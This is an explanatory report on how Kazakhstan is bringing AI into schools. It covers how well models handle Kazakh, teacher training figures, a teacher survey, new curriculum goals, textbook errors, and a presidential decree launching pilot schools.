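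Kazakh textbooks call the numerator *алым*, which can also mean a levy, and the denominator *бөлім*, which also means a department or a section of a book. A model might use a different term from the textbook's, or a Russian one, and leave pupils wondering whether it means something new. A small difference in wording can also change the mathematics. "Increase by 5" is *5-ке арттыру*, while "increase five times" is *5 есе арттыру*. A sentence with the wrong phrase is still correct Kazakh, so a spelling checker won't flag it.

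The teacher also has to use judgment with the marking scheme. A pupil who uses 24 as the common denominator in the third task gets 14/24, which equals 7/12. If the scheme lists only 7/12, the teacher has to decide, ideally before the lesson, whether the unsimplified answer earns full marks.

After the lesson, the teacher could upload the pupils' answers without their names and ask ChatGPT to group the mistakes. It might find that several children added the denominators together, which would be a useful starting point for the next lesson. It might also misread a handwritten 1 as a 7. Under the ministry's rule the teacher sets the final grade, so the teacher has both the right and the duty to correct such errors. The rule has little effect if the teacher accepts 30 suggested marks without opening the work. Any measurement of the hours saved has to include the time it takes to check the marks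 properly.

### Why Kazakh is harder than Russian or English

More than 22 million people speak Kazakh, but the shortage of Kazakh training text still affects how well models handle ordinary school language. A common English classroom phrase will have appeared in far more worksheets in a model's training text than its Kazakh equivalent. A model can express in Kazakh some facts that appeared in its training text only in Russian, but the result may read like a translation even when it is factually right.

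The structure of Kazakh words adds to the problem. Kazakh is agglutinative, meaning it builds words by adding endings one after another, each with its own meaning. *Мектеп* is "school". Adding *-тер* makes it plural, *-іміз* adds "our" and *-де* adds "in", so *мектептерімізде* means "in our schools". A noun can take many combinations of endings, and most of the resulting forms are rare even when the noun is common.

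This matters because a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, before the model processes it. In the most common method, byte-pair encoding, the developer starts with the smallest units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list of tokens reaches a fixed size. If the sample is mostly English, frequent English words become single tokens, while a long Kazakh word tends to stay in several pieces, and the cuts may fall in the middle of an ending.

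Kazakh written in Cyrillic also starts at a disadvantage because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic letter. "In our schools" takes 14 bytes, including spaces, while *мектептерімізде* takes 30. The merging then shortens both by amounts that vary between tokenizers, so the byte ratio only roughly indicates the token ratio.

Splitting the same sentence into more tokens takes more computing, and a long document fills the model's working space sooner. Where OpenAI charges by the token, as it does for the Word sidebar, a Kazakh text also costs more if it splits into more tokens than its English version. Quality can suffer too, because the model has to learn a word's meaning from fragments that also appear in many unrelated words.

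Tukenov (2026), in *SozKZ*, attributes both problems to developers giving small languages little of a multilingual model's capacity and using tokenizers that fit agglutinative words badly. Tukenov, an independent researcher, therefore trained a family of small models from scratch on 9 billion tokens of Kazakh, with a 50,000-token vocabulary made for the language. *KazByte* (2026) instead adapts Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to work on groups of bytes, which avoids the standard tokenizer.

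### What tests in Kazakh have measured

*Kazakh, Azerbaijani Emerge as Fastest-Growing Languages on ChatGPT* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on a podcast in June 2026 that Azerbaijani and Kazakh were the fastest-growing languages among the company's consumers. This growth reflects demand and does not show how well ChatGPT handles the language. Use can grow very fast in a language that starts with few users, and people may keep using a tool whose grammar they have to correct. Friar was also speaking about the consumer product rather than teachers' use of ChatGPT Edu, and more than 70% of the consumer product's users in Kazakhstan are between 18 and 34.

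OpenAI advertises support for over 50 languages, but neither the company nor El.kz, in its account of the rollout, gave a measure of accuracy in Kazakh. Support may mean only that the model usually produces understandable text in a language, which is not enough for a test paper.

The clearest direct evidence on how an OpenAI model handles Kazakh comes from a model that is now outdated. *KazQAD* (2024), a collection of factual questions and answers in Kazakh, includes a test of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. The researchers told it to answer briefly in Kazakh and compared its words with the correct answers. Kazakh word endings change with a word's role in the sentence, so they first reduced every word to its dictionary form to avoid marking a correct name wrong for having a different ending.

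GPT-3.5 did markedly worse than the systems built for the task. It once named Kazakh as the language of communication between ethnic groups in Kazakhstan, when the correct answer was Russian. Such answers can be hard to grade. Asked for the name of Gorbachev's reform, the model gave the Russian word *перестройка* (perestroika), while the reference answer was a Kazakh phrase. The researchers accepted it, though a history teacher might have wanted the Kazakh term.

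OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 with far stronger models, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to how often a teacher will see factual errors today. The same kinds of errors are still worth checking for, especially in questions about Kazakhstan, where training text is scarcest.

Newer tests have mostly examined small models that anyone can download. Tukenov used 7,111 multiple-choice questions about Kazakh culture, history and traditions, divided into 18 categories. Each has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. According to *KazByte*, the researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option, adjusts for length and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model does not have to write an answer. Scoring whole answers keeps a model from gaining or losing points merely because its tokenizer splits words differently.

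| Model | Parameters | Score on the Kazakh culture test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25% |
| Smallest SozKZ model | 50 million | 22.8% |
| Largest SozKZ model | 600 million | 30.3% |
| Meta's Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 billion | 32.0% |

Tukenov concluded that small models made for one language can compete with larger multilingual ones at much lower cost. The largest SozKZ model came close to a Llama model roughly twice its size. In a separate test of sorting texts by topic, it scored 25.5% and beat every multilingual model of up to 2 billion parameters in the comparison. But a score of 30.3% on the culture test is only about 380 more correct answers than guessing would give across the full set, and none of these models is accurate enough to help a history teacher. The experiment also changed the training text and the tokenizer together, so it does not show how much each contributed. ChatGPT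 runs on far larger models, so these scores are not an estimate of how well it handles Kazakh.

The KazMMLU benchmark is closer to school work because it consists of school and professional exam questions in Kazakh and Russian. A lower score in Kazakh than in Russian would be a useful warning for Kazakh-language schools, provided the two sets of questions are equally difficult. Even a high score wouldn't show that a model can write a clear explanation for an 11-year-old with correct word endings, which is harder than picking the right option.

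### KazLLM and AlemLLM

The weaknesses described above are part of the case for Kazakhstan's two national language models, KazLLM and AlemLLM. Developers who put Kazakh first can collect more Kazakh text, choose a tokenizer that suits the language's word endings and have local teachers correct the terminology. But a model's general ability depends largely on computing power and data, and OpenAI has vastly more of both, so a national model could write more natural Kazakh than ChatGPT but make more mistakes with fractions.

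Whether a model's command of Kazakh or its accuracy matters more depends on the subject. Style and cultural knowledge may matter most for a Kazakh literature lesson, while a physics teacher might prefer the model that gets the calculation right and then correct a few Kazakh word endings by hand. A leaderboard with one overall score for each model would not show which model suits which subject.

The Ministry of Education could compare ChatGPT Edu, KazLLM and AlemLLM at modest cost by running a few hundred real requests from teachers, in Kazakh and in Russian, through each system. Experienced subject teachers would then mark the results without knowing which system had produced them. They would score the facts, the textbook terms and the grammar separately, and record how many minutes of editing each draft needed before they would use it in class.

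## How teachers were trained and how they use AI

For many teachers in Kazakhstan, formal AI training began with a free online course. Orleu, the Ministry of Education's national center for teachers' professional development, launched it with UNESCO shortly before the 2025–26 school year, according to Tengrinews.kz's *Teachers in Kazakhstan have started being trained in AI*. The government signed its memorandum with OpenAI in November 2025, so the first teachers to finish the course had learned about AI tools in general, not about the ChatGPT Edu accounts that some of them later received.

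### The national course

The course is called *The Learning Process with AI*, and its subtitle mentions generative models and "prompt engineering", which means wording requests so that a model returns something useful. Orleu's *Differentiated support for teachers* lists the course's subjects as lesson planning, teaching materials, visual presentation of content and prompt writing. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Free AI Training for Teachers Nationwide* adds test design and ethical standards. Teachers from any region can register on Orleu's website and study when it suits them.

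Orleu adapted its training material from two short Russian-language courses, one on generative AI in higher education and the other on prompt engineering for university teachers, according to UNESCO-ICHEI. That UNESCO-backed center for innovation in higher education produced the courses with UNESCO's institute for information technologies in education. In a conference presentation, Bi Xiaohan of UNESCO described Orleu's version as a Kazakh translation with examples that fit national priorities.

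The university origin matters because lecturers and schoolteachers do different jobs. A lecturer usually has some freedom over the syllabus and can ask adult students to try a chatbot and criticize its answers. A grade 3 teacher has to meet a goal set in the official program and will mostly use the tool alone, before the lesson. General advice on prompts carries over well to schoolteaching, but advice on classroom use does so less well, so how useful the training is to schoolteachers depends largely on how thoroughly Orleu replaced the examples.

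In its description, Orleu does not say how many hours or modules the course has, or what a teacher must do to earn a certificate. The ministry counted over 200,000 completions by September 11, 2025, less than two weeks into the school year, which suggests the course was short.

The center has published much more about a smaller course on financial literacy, which it ran with the National Bank for 5,627 teachers. It reported an average knowledge gain of 22.5%, teachers' confidence in five skills on a scale of one to five, and webinars held after the course. Comparable results for the AI course would be much better evidence of its quality than the number of people who finished it.

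### From 200,000 to 350,000

The Astana Times wrote in the same September report that over 200,000 teachers had completed the course, but only a little over 140,000 had received certificates "at the start of the new academic year", and thousands were still studying. The simplest explanation is that the totals refer to different dates. The certificate count is for the beginning of September and the completions were announced on the 11th, so some 60,000 teachers may have finished in between.

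Some teachers may also have finished the course without earning a certificate. Orleu makes a similar distinction for another online course, which 6,757 teachers in the Keleshek network of schools completed, 6,215 of them (92%) successfully. The equivalent share for the AI course would be about 70%. That looks low by comparison, which makes it more likely that timing explains at least part of the gap.

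By about June 2026 the official total of trained teachers had risen to over 350,000. El.kz and a sponsored Euronews article, *How this country is adopting AI in schools* (Marabai, 2026), said these teachers had completed training in how to apply AI in education. But Silk Way TV's *AI to be introduced in Kazakh schools starting September 1* said the same 350,000 had taken courses on digital technologies, "including the integration of AI assistants". By that description, the total could include teachers whose course covered AI as only one of several topics.

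The figure of "350,000 teachers" could be a count of individual people, or officials could have added up several courses and counted anyone who took two of them twice. The registration figures give some reason to suspect double counting. Bi reported over 324,000 registrations for the Orleu course, in a presentation whose date is unclear. Even if 92% of those teachers had passed, there would have been only about 298,000 successful completions. At that rate, 350,000 completions would require about 380,000 registrations. Registrations may have kept rising after Bi's count, but a total for several courses seems more likely.

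In 2026 Suleimenova, the education minister, told the investor Kai-Fu Lee that 100,000 teachers had completed training and received certificates in using ChatGPT and other AI tools, according to the Ministry of Education's *Zhuldyz Suleimenova discussed the strategic directions of digital transformation in education*. This is fewer than the 140,000 certificates from the previous September, so it can hardly be an up-to-date count for the Orleu course. It may describe a separate program. It also equals the number of ChatGPT Edu licenses in the ministry's first batch, which could be a coincidence or mean that the ministry trained the people who were to receive them.

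| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of September 2025 | Over 140,000 | Certificates from the Orleu course | The Astana Times |
| September 11, 2025 | Over 200,000 | Teachers who had completed the Orleu course | The Astana Times |
| Unclear | Over 324,000 | Teachers registered for the Orleu course | Bi |
| 2026 | 100,000 | Teachers with certificates in using ChatGPT and other AI tools | Ministry of Education |
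| About June 2026 | Over 350,000 | Teachers trained in AI, or in digital technologies including AI | El.kz, Silk Way TV |

If the 350,000 are all different people, they must be nearly all the teachers in general schools. With 3.9 million pupils, that would be about 11 pupils per teacher, which is believable because so many of the country's rural schools are tiny. The total may also include kindergarten and college staff, in which case some schoolteachers have not yet been trained.

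Near-universal training is possible in a centralized system, where an education department can tell its schools to enroll every teacher. The published totals do not separate volunteers from teachers whose principals signed them up. In September 2025, participation was highest in the southern city of Shymkent and the southern regions of Turkistan and Zhambyl, and most participants taught in primary schools. Primary teachers have a practical reason to be interested, since they usually prepare lessons in several subjects for the same class, but pressure from a local department could produce the same pattern.

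The 350,000 is a running total, because training continued after June. Orda.kz's *AI Faculties for Educators to Open in Kazakhstan* reported that the ministry's board had already listed AI training for teachers among its coming reforms at a meeting to review 2025. In August 2026, according to Басенова, the ministry was still preparing guidance for teachers on using AI effectively and safely, and the revised school programs were awaiting approval. Teachers certified in September 2025 will need at least a short update, because they finished almost a year before that guidance was ready.

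### Training for ChatGPT Edu and for the pilot schools

The joint sessions with OpenAI's specialists, due to start in January 2026, are separate from the Orleu course and cover ChatGPT Edu itself. The best-documented sessions took place during OpenAI's June visit and were not mainly for schoolteachers.

Forbes.kz reported that the visit opened on June 2 in Astana with executive sessions on introducing AI into organizations, its effect on the world economy, and education in an age of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The next day OpenAI went to Almaty for a ChatGPT Edu seminar at the International Educational Corporation, a private university. Representatives of 98 universities attended, according to the corporation's *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming Part of Kazakhstan's Higher Education System* (2026).

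Suleimenova also discussed teacher training with OpenAI's Valerie Focke. The Ministry of Education's *Minister of Education Discusses the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Education with OpenAI* describes an exchange of ideas and the ministry's interest in "exploring and adopting innovative solutions", but not a timetable of classes for schools. University leaders may pass on what they learned to their staff. A teacher in a village school is more likely to have learned to use ChatGPT Edu from a colleague, from Bilim Group's guidance or by trying it out.

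The third kind of training is for schools in the AI pilot. El.kz reported plans for summer courses on digital pedagogy, new teaching methods and using AI during lessons. Deputy education minister Sergei Companiec told Marabai that teachers in small rural schools would have their own program and would learn to use "the tools developed and introduced as part of the pilot". Those tools include the National AI Education Platform.

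Using that platform requires different skills from drafting a worksheet in ChatGPT. During class, the teacher has to decide whether an alert about a struggling pupil deserves attention, and what to do if the software's assessment of the child is wrong. A certificate in prompt writing does little to prepare teachers for these decisions. The pilot courses can also be more intensive than the national one, because only ten schools began in September and few teachers were involved.

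### Passing a test and writing a prompt

*Құзыреттілік парадоксын еңсеру* ("Overcoming the Competence Paradox") examines whether teachers who know about AI can also use it well. Кауысова and Алмабекова, who teach computing at a Nazarbayev Intellectual School in Almaty, part of a network of selective state-funded schools, analyzed the gap between 46 teachers' test results and the quality of the prompts those teachers wrote.

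They drew on the American psychologist John Anderson's ACT* theory, which separates declarative knowledge (facts a person can state) from procedural knowledge (things a person can do). In his account, people start a new skill by consciously applying facts and instructions. With practice, these turn into procedures they can carry out without recalling each rule. A short course can supply the facts, but the practice takes longer.

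Кауысова and Алмабекова argue for treating prompt writing as part of lesson design. On that view, the hard part is deciding what pupils should learn and how to tell whether they have learned it, and the wording of the prompt follows from those decisions. A teacher may know what a good prompt contains but not apply it. For example, a hypothetical teacher correctly answers a test question by saying that a prompt should include the grade, the learning goal, the pupils' prior knowledge and the form of the result. On a busy evening, the same teacher types "make a test on fractions" and gets 15 questions, half of them too hard for the class.

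A group of 46 cannot show how common the problem is across the country. But the study raises serious doubt about using certificates to measure readiness, particularly if a course awards them for correct quiz answers.

### What 7,223 teachers reported

The largest set of figures on how Kazakh teachers use AI comes from a 2026 survey of 7,223 teachers in all 20 regions and big cities. Sholpan Karinova, a secretary of the ruling Amanat party, presented the results on June 10 in the newspaper Казахстанская правда. In *Учителя готовы к переменам* ("Teachers Are Ready for Change"), Karinova (2026) reports that 47.9% use AI tools when planning lessons, and 45.7% turn to them, as well as to colleagues, for ideas and professional support. Teachers use the tools to create tasks, look for examples and adapt materials to pupils of different abilities.

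It is not clear who conducted the survey or how they chose the teachers, and this matters more than the sample size. In a simple random sample of 7,223, the margin of error on the 47.9% would be only about 1.2 percentage points. But if the questionnaire went out online and teachers who use AI were twice as likely to fill it in as those who don't, a true rate of about 31% would appear as 47.9%, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Teachers may also have given the answers they thought their employers wanted, especially if the request came through their school.

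Karinova's results also call for caution because she is a party official. She published them less than a month after President Tokayev's decree on AI in schools and concluded that state policy meets a real demand among teachers. She has an interest in that conclusion and could choose which results to highlight. The numbers may still be accurate, and she also reported several that are awkward for the policy. Independent researchers would need the questionnaire and the full data to check her interpretation.

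Over 93% of the teachers said they were ready to use new teaching methods and tools, but this is weak evidence that they were ready to use AI, since few people would say otherwise in a survey and the statement covers much more than AI. Karinova also wrote that active users of AI offer tasks at several levels of difficulty much more often than other teachers do. AI may well make this easier, but it is just as plausible that energetic teachers both try new software and take more trouble over individual pupils. In every experience group, between 71% and 77% of teachers said they constantly adapt tasks to pupils' needs, so the habit is widespread with or without AI.

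The training total suggests that nearly every teacher has had training, but in the survey just under half said they use AI to plan lessons. If both figures are right, about half of the trained teachers do not use it for the task that the Orleu course puts first. Some may have tried it and found that checking an AI draft took as long as writing the plan themselves. Over 41% said they most wanted professional development in AI, the highest share for any subject. Teachers who have already taken a course may want a more advanced one, or the first may have left them unsure what to do.

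The survey also suggests that most of this activity happens outside ChatGPT Edu. If 47.9% of 350,000 teachers used AI to plan lessons, that would be about 168,000 people, almost four times the 44,000 active educators OpenAI counted in the first month. The comparison is rough because more people will have started using their accounts after that month, but many teachers were probably using free ChatGPT or other companies' tools.

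Teachers were more worried about their pupils' use of AI than about their own. In the survey, 61.5% feared that pupils would become less independent, 58% feared weaker critical thinking and 54.2% saw risks to academic honesty. These are teachers' expectations, and the survey cannot show whether pupils' thinking has suffered. But the worry has a practical basis, because almost half said it can be hard to tell whether a pupil used AI for an assignment.

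Keeping pupils out of ChatGPT Edu does little about this, since they can open a free chatbot at home. Karinova concluded that schools will have to rethink how they assess pupils. A grade 8 history teacher, for example, might give less weight to the essay written at home and more to a short conversation in which the pupil explains and defends it. With 30 pupils and five minutes each, one round of these conversations would take two and a half hours of lesson time.

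## AI in the school curriculum

Pupils get no ChatGPT Edu accounts, but many already use free chatbots, and schools are now supposed to teach them to use them sensibly. The Ministry of Education has added AI to the two renamed computing subjects, which children already studied. It has not made AI a separate subject, although Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported in August 2026 that schools would teach it as one.

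Raushan Bapisheva, a senior researcher at the ministry's Altynsarin National Academy of Education, told Kazakhstanskaya Pravda that the ministry was doing more than changing the names. She said children already use AI every day, so a school's main task is to teach them to use it effectively, consciously and responsibly.

### The 43 goals by grade

A learning goal describes what a pupil should know or be able to do, and teachers plan lessons and marking around it. Astana TV gave the fullest account of how the ministry divided the new goals.

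| Grades | Sections of the program | Goals | Average per grade | What pupils learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Media Literacy and AI | 17 | 4.3 | AI through everyday examples, digital safety, protecting personal data |
| 5–9 | Computational Thinking and Programming; Health, Safety and AI | 14 | 2.8 | Using AI in study, writing prompts, checking answers, cybersecurity, academic honesty |
| 10–11 | Data Management and AI | 12 | 6.0 | Machine learning, neural networks, data analysis, applied cryptography |

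Grades 5–9 have the fewest new goals per year, but those goals address teachers' biggest worries, which are whether pupils check a chatbot's answers and whether they hand in its work as their own. Goals differ in size, so the averages are only a rough guide to teaching time. Some of the 43 goals may have little to do with AI. For example, cryptography, the science of keeping data secret, and the protection of personal data would belong in a computing course even if it didn't cover AI.

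The ministry's August announcement summarized the goals by topic and did not give their wording. The tasks below are invented examples of how a teacher might test each stage.

In grade 3, a teacher could show the class 20 photographs of red apples and 20 of green pears, explain that a program has learned to tell the fruits apart using only these pictures, and ask what it will call a green apple. A child who answers "probably a pear, because all the green ones were pears" has understood that such a program depends on its examples. For digital safety, the teacher could describe a game that requests a child's full name, school and photograph, and ask which of these to keep private.

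By grade 7, pupils should be able to write a prompt whose answer they can check. "Tell me about our capital" is likely to produce a page of general text, but "When did Kazakhstan's capital last change its name, and what was it called before?" has a short answer: it changed from Nur-Sultan back to Astana in September 2022. Pupils would confirm both facts in a dated source other than a chatbot, then hand in the prompt, the chatbot's answer and their own corrections. The exercise would also test academic honesty, since the teacher could see which part of the work was the pupil's own.

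A grade 10 task could use a single artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. The neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called the bias. Suppose the neuron is a spam filter that blocks any message scoring above zero. Each link in the message has a weight of 2, a known sender has a weight of −3, and the bias is −1. A message with two links scores 3 if the sender is unknown, so the filter blocks it. The same message scores 0 if the sender is known, so the filter lets it through.

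But a message with one link from a new classmate scores 1, and the filter blocks that too. The teacher could ask pupils to change one number so that the filter lets the classmate's message through but still blocks the stranger's message with two links. A bias of −2 works because the scores become 0 and 2. In machine learning, a computer makes many such adjustments using examples that people have labeled.

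Teachers can use the same spam filter to introduce data analysis. If 10 of 100 messages are spam, a filter that blocks nothing is right 90% of the time but useless. A pupil who can explain why can also question accuracy claims in advertisements for AI products.

### From draft to classroom

Three official documents determine what a Kazakh school teaches. The state standard sets out what pupils must achieve, the model study plan divides the week's lessons among subjects, and the model program for each subject lists its content and goals. The ministry said it had updated all three.

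Tokayev asked for AI in schools at the August 2025 teachers' conference, and the ministry began work the next month. The AI law and the May 2026 decree later gave the work its legal basis. The ministry tried out the new programs during the 2025–26 school year, so at least some of the drafting and testing must have overlapped. It called the trial a success and said experts had reviewed the programs favorably, but in its August announcement it did not say how many schools took part or what their pupils had learned. A one-year trial can show whether teachers understand the goals and whether the lessons fit the timetable, but not whether a child who starts in grade 1 will be ready for neural networks in grade 10.

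Schools were also using other AI lessons that year. Before the year began, Zhaslan Madiyev, then the minister of digital development, announced a pilot with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to primeminister.kz's *Kazakhstan’s schools will launch AI education*. Grades 1–4 would start with MIT's free Day of AI lessons, which last 30 to 60 minutes and come with assignments and notes for teachers in Kazakh and Russian. Other grades would follow once the materials had been adapted further. *"Day of AI Qazaqstan" Initiative Launched in Secondary Education* (2026) describes a broader version that also brings AI into mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

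The announcements do not describe the MIT lessons as the trial of the 43 goals. If those lessons made up much of the trial, its favorable result is better evidence for a set of ready-made lessons than for the Kazakh program.

On August 6, 2026, less than four weeks before the start of term, the programs were still awaiting approval. Two days later Казахстанская правда quoted Bapisheva as saying that they were in the final stage. By August 17, Караван reported, the ministry was explaining how primary schools would grade the renamed subject from September, which suggests officials expected approval in time. But the August and September reports give no number or date for an approval order, and Ак Жайык left the renamed subjects out of its September 1 list of changes for the new school year. A newspaper could easily omit a change to two existing subjects, so the omission is weak evidence of a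 delay. Teaching under the new programs probably began in September, although direct confirmation is missing. Even if approval came in mid-August, teachers had only about two weeks to plan from the final text.

### Grades, hours and teachers

Primary pupils now get marks for Digital Literacy and Artificial Intelligence. First deputy education minister Shynar Akparova said schools had not previously assessed it or music, art, physical education or craft lessons separately. Teachers will now assess pupils every day through individual work and practical, creative, research and team projects, and sum up the results once a quarter.

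Projects suit this subject better than a written test, because a child can memorize the rule "do not share your address" and still type their address into a game. But responsible behavior is hard to mark fairly, and teachers will need examples of good and weak work. The Altynsarin academy's assessment center is supposed to provide support.

The August announcements do not say how many lessons the new goals will take. Before the revision, schools in Astana had 16 hours for AI in the Informatics program. Қойшыбай (2025), in *Жасанды интеллекттің мектептегі білім беру жүйесіне енгізілуін негіздейтін концептуалды педагогикалық модель*, judged this too little time to combine theory and practice properly. If the 26 goals for grades 5–11 had to fit into those 16 hours, each would get about 0.6 of a lesson. The spam filter alone could take longer than that. Unless the ministry has added time, teachers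 must cut something else from Informatics or cover AI quickly.

Schools may struggle to find extra time. According to Ак Жайык, they also began three new compulsory courses in September: Foundations of the Constitution in grades 5–7, Law and Order in grades 8–11, and Personal Safety in grades 5–11.

Because AI is part of existing subjects, the teachers of those subjects presumably teach it. Orleu's course prepared them to use AI in their own work, but a grade 11 teacher now has to explain how a neural network learns. In August 2025 the government also announced professional development courses at three levels, according to primeminister.kz's *President's Instructions*. The courses could help if the highest level covers machine learning.

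Schools also need a working internet connection for lessons on prompts. Before the 2025–26 school year, Madiyev counted 125 schools with no internet and 3,254 that were online without fiber-optic cable. Kazakhtelecom was due to connect 2,010 schools to fiber by the end of 2026. Without a connection, pupils can still do the apple exercise or calculate the neuron's score on paper, but they cannot see how a chatbot's answer changes when they rewrite the question.

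### What international frameworks add

UNESCO's 2024 AI competency framework for school students has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centered mindset, ethics, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. In each area, students progress from understanding to applying to creating. The OECD and the European Commission released a draft AI literacy framework in May 2025 that instead divides the subject into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it.

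Kazakhstan's goals cover much of the same material. Both frameworks include prompt writing and critical checking in some form, and the machine learning content in grades 10–11 goes well beyond learning to use a chatbot. The ministry's emphasis on limits and responsibility, also described in Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Adds AI to School Computer Science Classes*, fits both frameworks too.

The clearest gap in the ministry's summary is deciding whether to use AI at all, which the OECD and Commission draft treats as a skill. A pupil learning to structure an argument may gain more from writing a poor first draft alone than from improving a chatbot's good one, and lessons on better prompts do not teach pupils when to work without AI. The summary also does not mention unfair treatment by AI systems, who is responsible when they cause harm, or their effects on jobs and the environment. The full list of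 goals may include some of these topics.

It is also unclear how much pupils will build AI systems themselves. UNESCO expects them to define a problem, design a system and improve it after feedback. "Practical application" in grades 10–11 could mean that, or it could mean running a finished program on prepared data. Pupils would come much closer to UNESCO's aim if they collected their own fruit photographs, trained a small classifier and found out why it failed on green apples, but this would take several lessons.

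### Textbook errors and the AI pilot

New textbooks usually take longer to prepare than new programs. The programs were still unapproved in August, so many classes probably started the year with older computing textbooks and supplementary materials.

Meanwhile, the ministry's review of textbooks already in schools found about 700 errors across 16 subjects, including false and outdated information, according to *Kazakhstan Tests AI After Finding 700 Errors in School Textbooks* (Pokidaev, 2026). A grade 11 history book last updated in 2024 still called the capital Nur-Sultan. A pupil who checked a chatbot's correct answer, "Astana", against that book might mark it wrong.

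Publishers must correct and reissue the faulty books at their own expense, and the history book is due to be reissued in 2027. The ministry also referred the matter to financial investigators because some of the same errors had remained after an earlier round of public spending.

Pokidaev credits the ministry's review with finding the 700 errors and does not report that AI found them. By September 2026, 40 schools were using the AI pilot, called AI-oqulyq (*oqulyq* is Kazakh for "textbook"). It puts textbooks on one digital platform and adds AI tools for working with their content. The ministry is considering how AI could improve future editions, and the pilot should help show whether AI can catch such errors before books reach a classroom.

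Some of that work does not require generative AI. An ordinary text search can find every mention of Nur-Sultan, although an editor must leave the name alone in passages about 2019 to 2022. A language model could help more with contradictions, such as two chapters that give different dates for the same battle. It is less reliable at detecting the heroes and events that, Tokayev complained in August, appeared in history materials but had never existed. The model may have too little information about a local figure to tell an obscure person from an invented one.

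False alarms would also create work. Suppose the books contain 100,000 factual statements, 700 of them wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the errors but also flags 1% of the correct statements. It would flag 630 real errors and 993 correct statements, and miss 70 errors. Editors would examine 1,623 statements instead of 100,000, which could still save a great deal of reading. But they would need to check each one against a reliable source, because accepting every suggestion would introduce more errors than it removed.

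## The presidential decree and the pilot schools

President Tokayev signed a decree on May 12, 2026 that gave the government less than four months to prepare schools for AI. The decree is separate from the agreement with OpenAI, and the Government of Kazakhstan's official summary, *The Head of State has signed the Decree*, mentions neither the company nor ChatGPT Edu. The decree aims to sustain the country's development as AI advances and to build a modern education system. It also aims to narrow the gap in quality between urban and rural schools, which is why the first pilot schools are in villages.

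The decree also requires the government to carry out the recommendations of Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who sits on Kazakhstan's Council for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. Lee founded the Chinese company 01.AI, which is running the pilot with the Ministry of Education and another company, Q.AI, according to Astana TV. Lee's company is therefore helping to carry out his own recommendations. Choosing 01.AI may have been the quickest way to find experienced developers, but the company has a commercial interest in the pilot's growth. Neither Astana TV nor Ак Жайык's account of the launch explains how the government chose the two companies.

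### Deadlines and results

| Deadline in 2026 | What the decree required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Proposals for a pilot project | Officials had selected 500 schools by about June |
| July 1 | A Comprehensive Plan for 2026–2029 | Ready on July 1, approved by the end of August |
| August 1 | Equipment and stable high-speed internet in pilot schools, and matching regional plans | Ten schools started on September 1; Almaty was still preparing its regional plan in late July |
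| September 1 | National standards for the use of AI | The Ministry of Education approved a standard in September |
| September 1 | A plan for teachers' continuous professional development | Adoption unconfirmed |

The Comprehensive Plan covers infrastructure, teacher training and the use of AI in lessons. The government had to approve it by July 1. On that day, it described the plan only as "prepared" in *Primary School Education to Be Updated in Kazakhstan*. Education minister Suleimenova reported the approval at a later session on preparations for the school year, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Educational programmes and standards in Kazakhstan have been revised*. The government therefore missed the deadline unless it approved the plan later on July 1.

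The work due by August 1 may also have run late. At the July session the ministry promised to finish the technical preparations before the school year began, possibly up to a month after the decree's deadline. On July 29 Almaty's education department said it aimed to approve the regional plan by the start of the school year, Тихонова reported.

At the annual teachers' conference in late August, Tokayev called the decree's poor implementation "a major shortcoming" and demanded urgent measures to regulate how children and teachers use AI, according to Pokidaev. He did not specify which targets the government had missed. They were most likely the Comprehensive Plan, the regional plans and the equipment, since the national standards were not yet overdue.

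The pilot began on September 1, days after the speech, and AI minister Madiyev opened the first lesson. Officials had announced that date months earlier, so the timing is not evidence that the criticism sped up the launch.

### The national standards

The Ministry of Education approved its standard for the use of AI in September, as Гани reported in *Между книгой и ИИ*. It met the 1 September deadline only if the approval came that day. Under the decree, the national standards must cover teaching materials made with AI, pupil assessment, and academic integrity.

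El.kz also reported that experts would have to review all digital educational content. They can review a textbook or a fixed set of exercises in advance, but not a new task that AI writes for a child during a lesson. The ministry could review the instructions and source materials that the software uses, then check samples of the tasks, but this would be a weaker safeguard than reading everything in advance.

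Before the decree, the government had already approved a framework that is also called "national standards". *Kazakhstan Approves National Standards for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026) describes a joint order by Madiyev and Gani Beisembayev, then the education minister, which approved the framework for AI in schools and colleges for 2025–2029. That article appeared in April 2026, so the framework cannot be the standard that the decree called for in May, but it covers many of the same topics. According to *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Standards in Education* (2026), the framework deals with ethics, personal data and academic integrity, and sets out three levels of teacher training.

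### Which 500 schools

According to El.kz, the 500 schools that officials selected with the regional and big-city governments included 250 small-staffed schools, 150 ordinary secondary schools and 100 from Keleshek, a state program of large new schools. But according to the government's account of the July session, the pilot will cover 500 small rural schools. Marabai also wrote of 500 "understaffed" rural schools, probably a loose translation of "small-staffed". The ministry may have changed the list between June and July, or officials may have simplified their description of it.

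The choice greatly affects who benefits. Ли (2026), in *Касым-Жомарт Токаев выступил на пленарном заседании Августовской конференции*, quotes Tokayev's figures of 217 Keleshek schools with places for 460,000 pupils, or about 2,100 each. At that size, a hundred schools would have room for some 212,000 children. The first five pilot schools in Pavlodar region average 60 pupils, and 250 schools of that size would have only 15,000. On El.kz's breakdown, most of the children in the pilot would therefore attend large new schools. If all 500 were small rural schools, they would have about 30,000 pupils in total.

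When choosing the schools, officials considered their internet quality, staff and readiness for digital tools. This is a sensible way to avoid a failed launch, but success in well-prepared villages would not show that the same lessons work in parts of the country where the connection is poor and staff are less confident with computers.

### Nineteen fourth-graders in Pavlodar region

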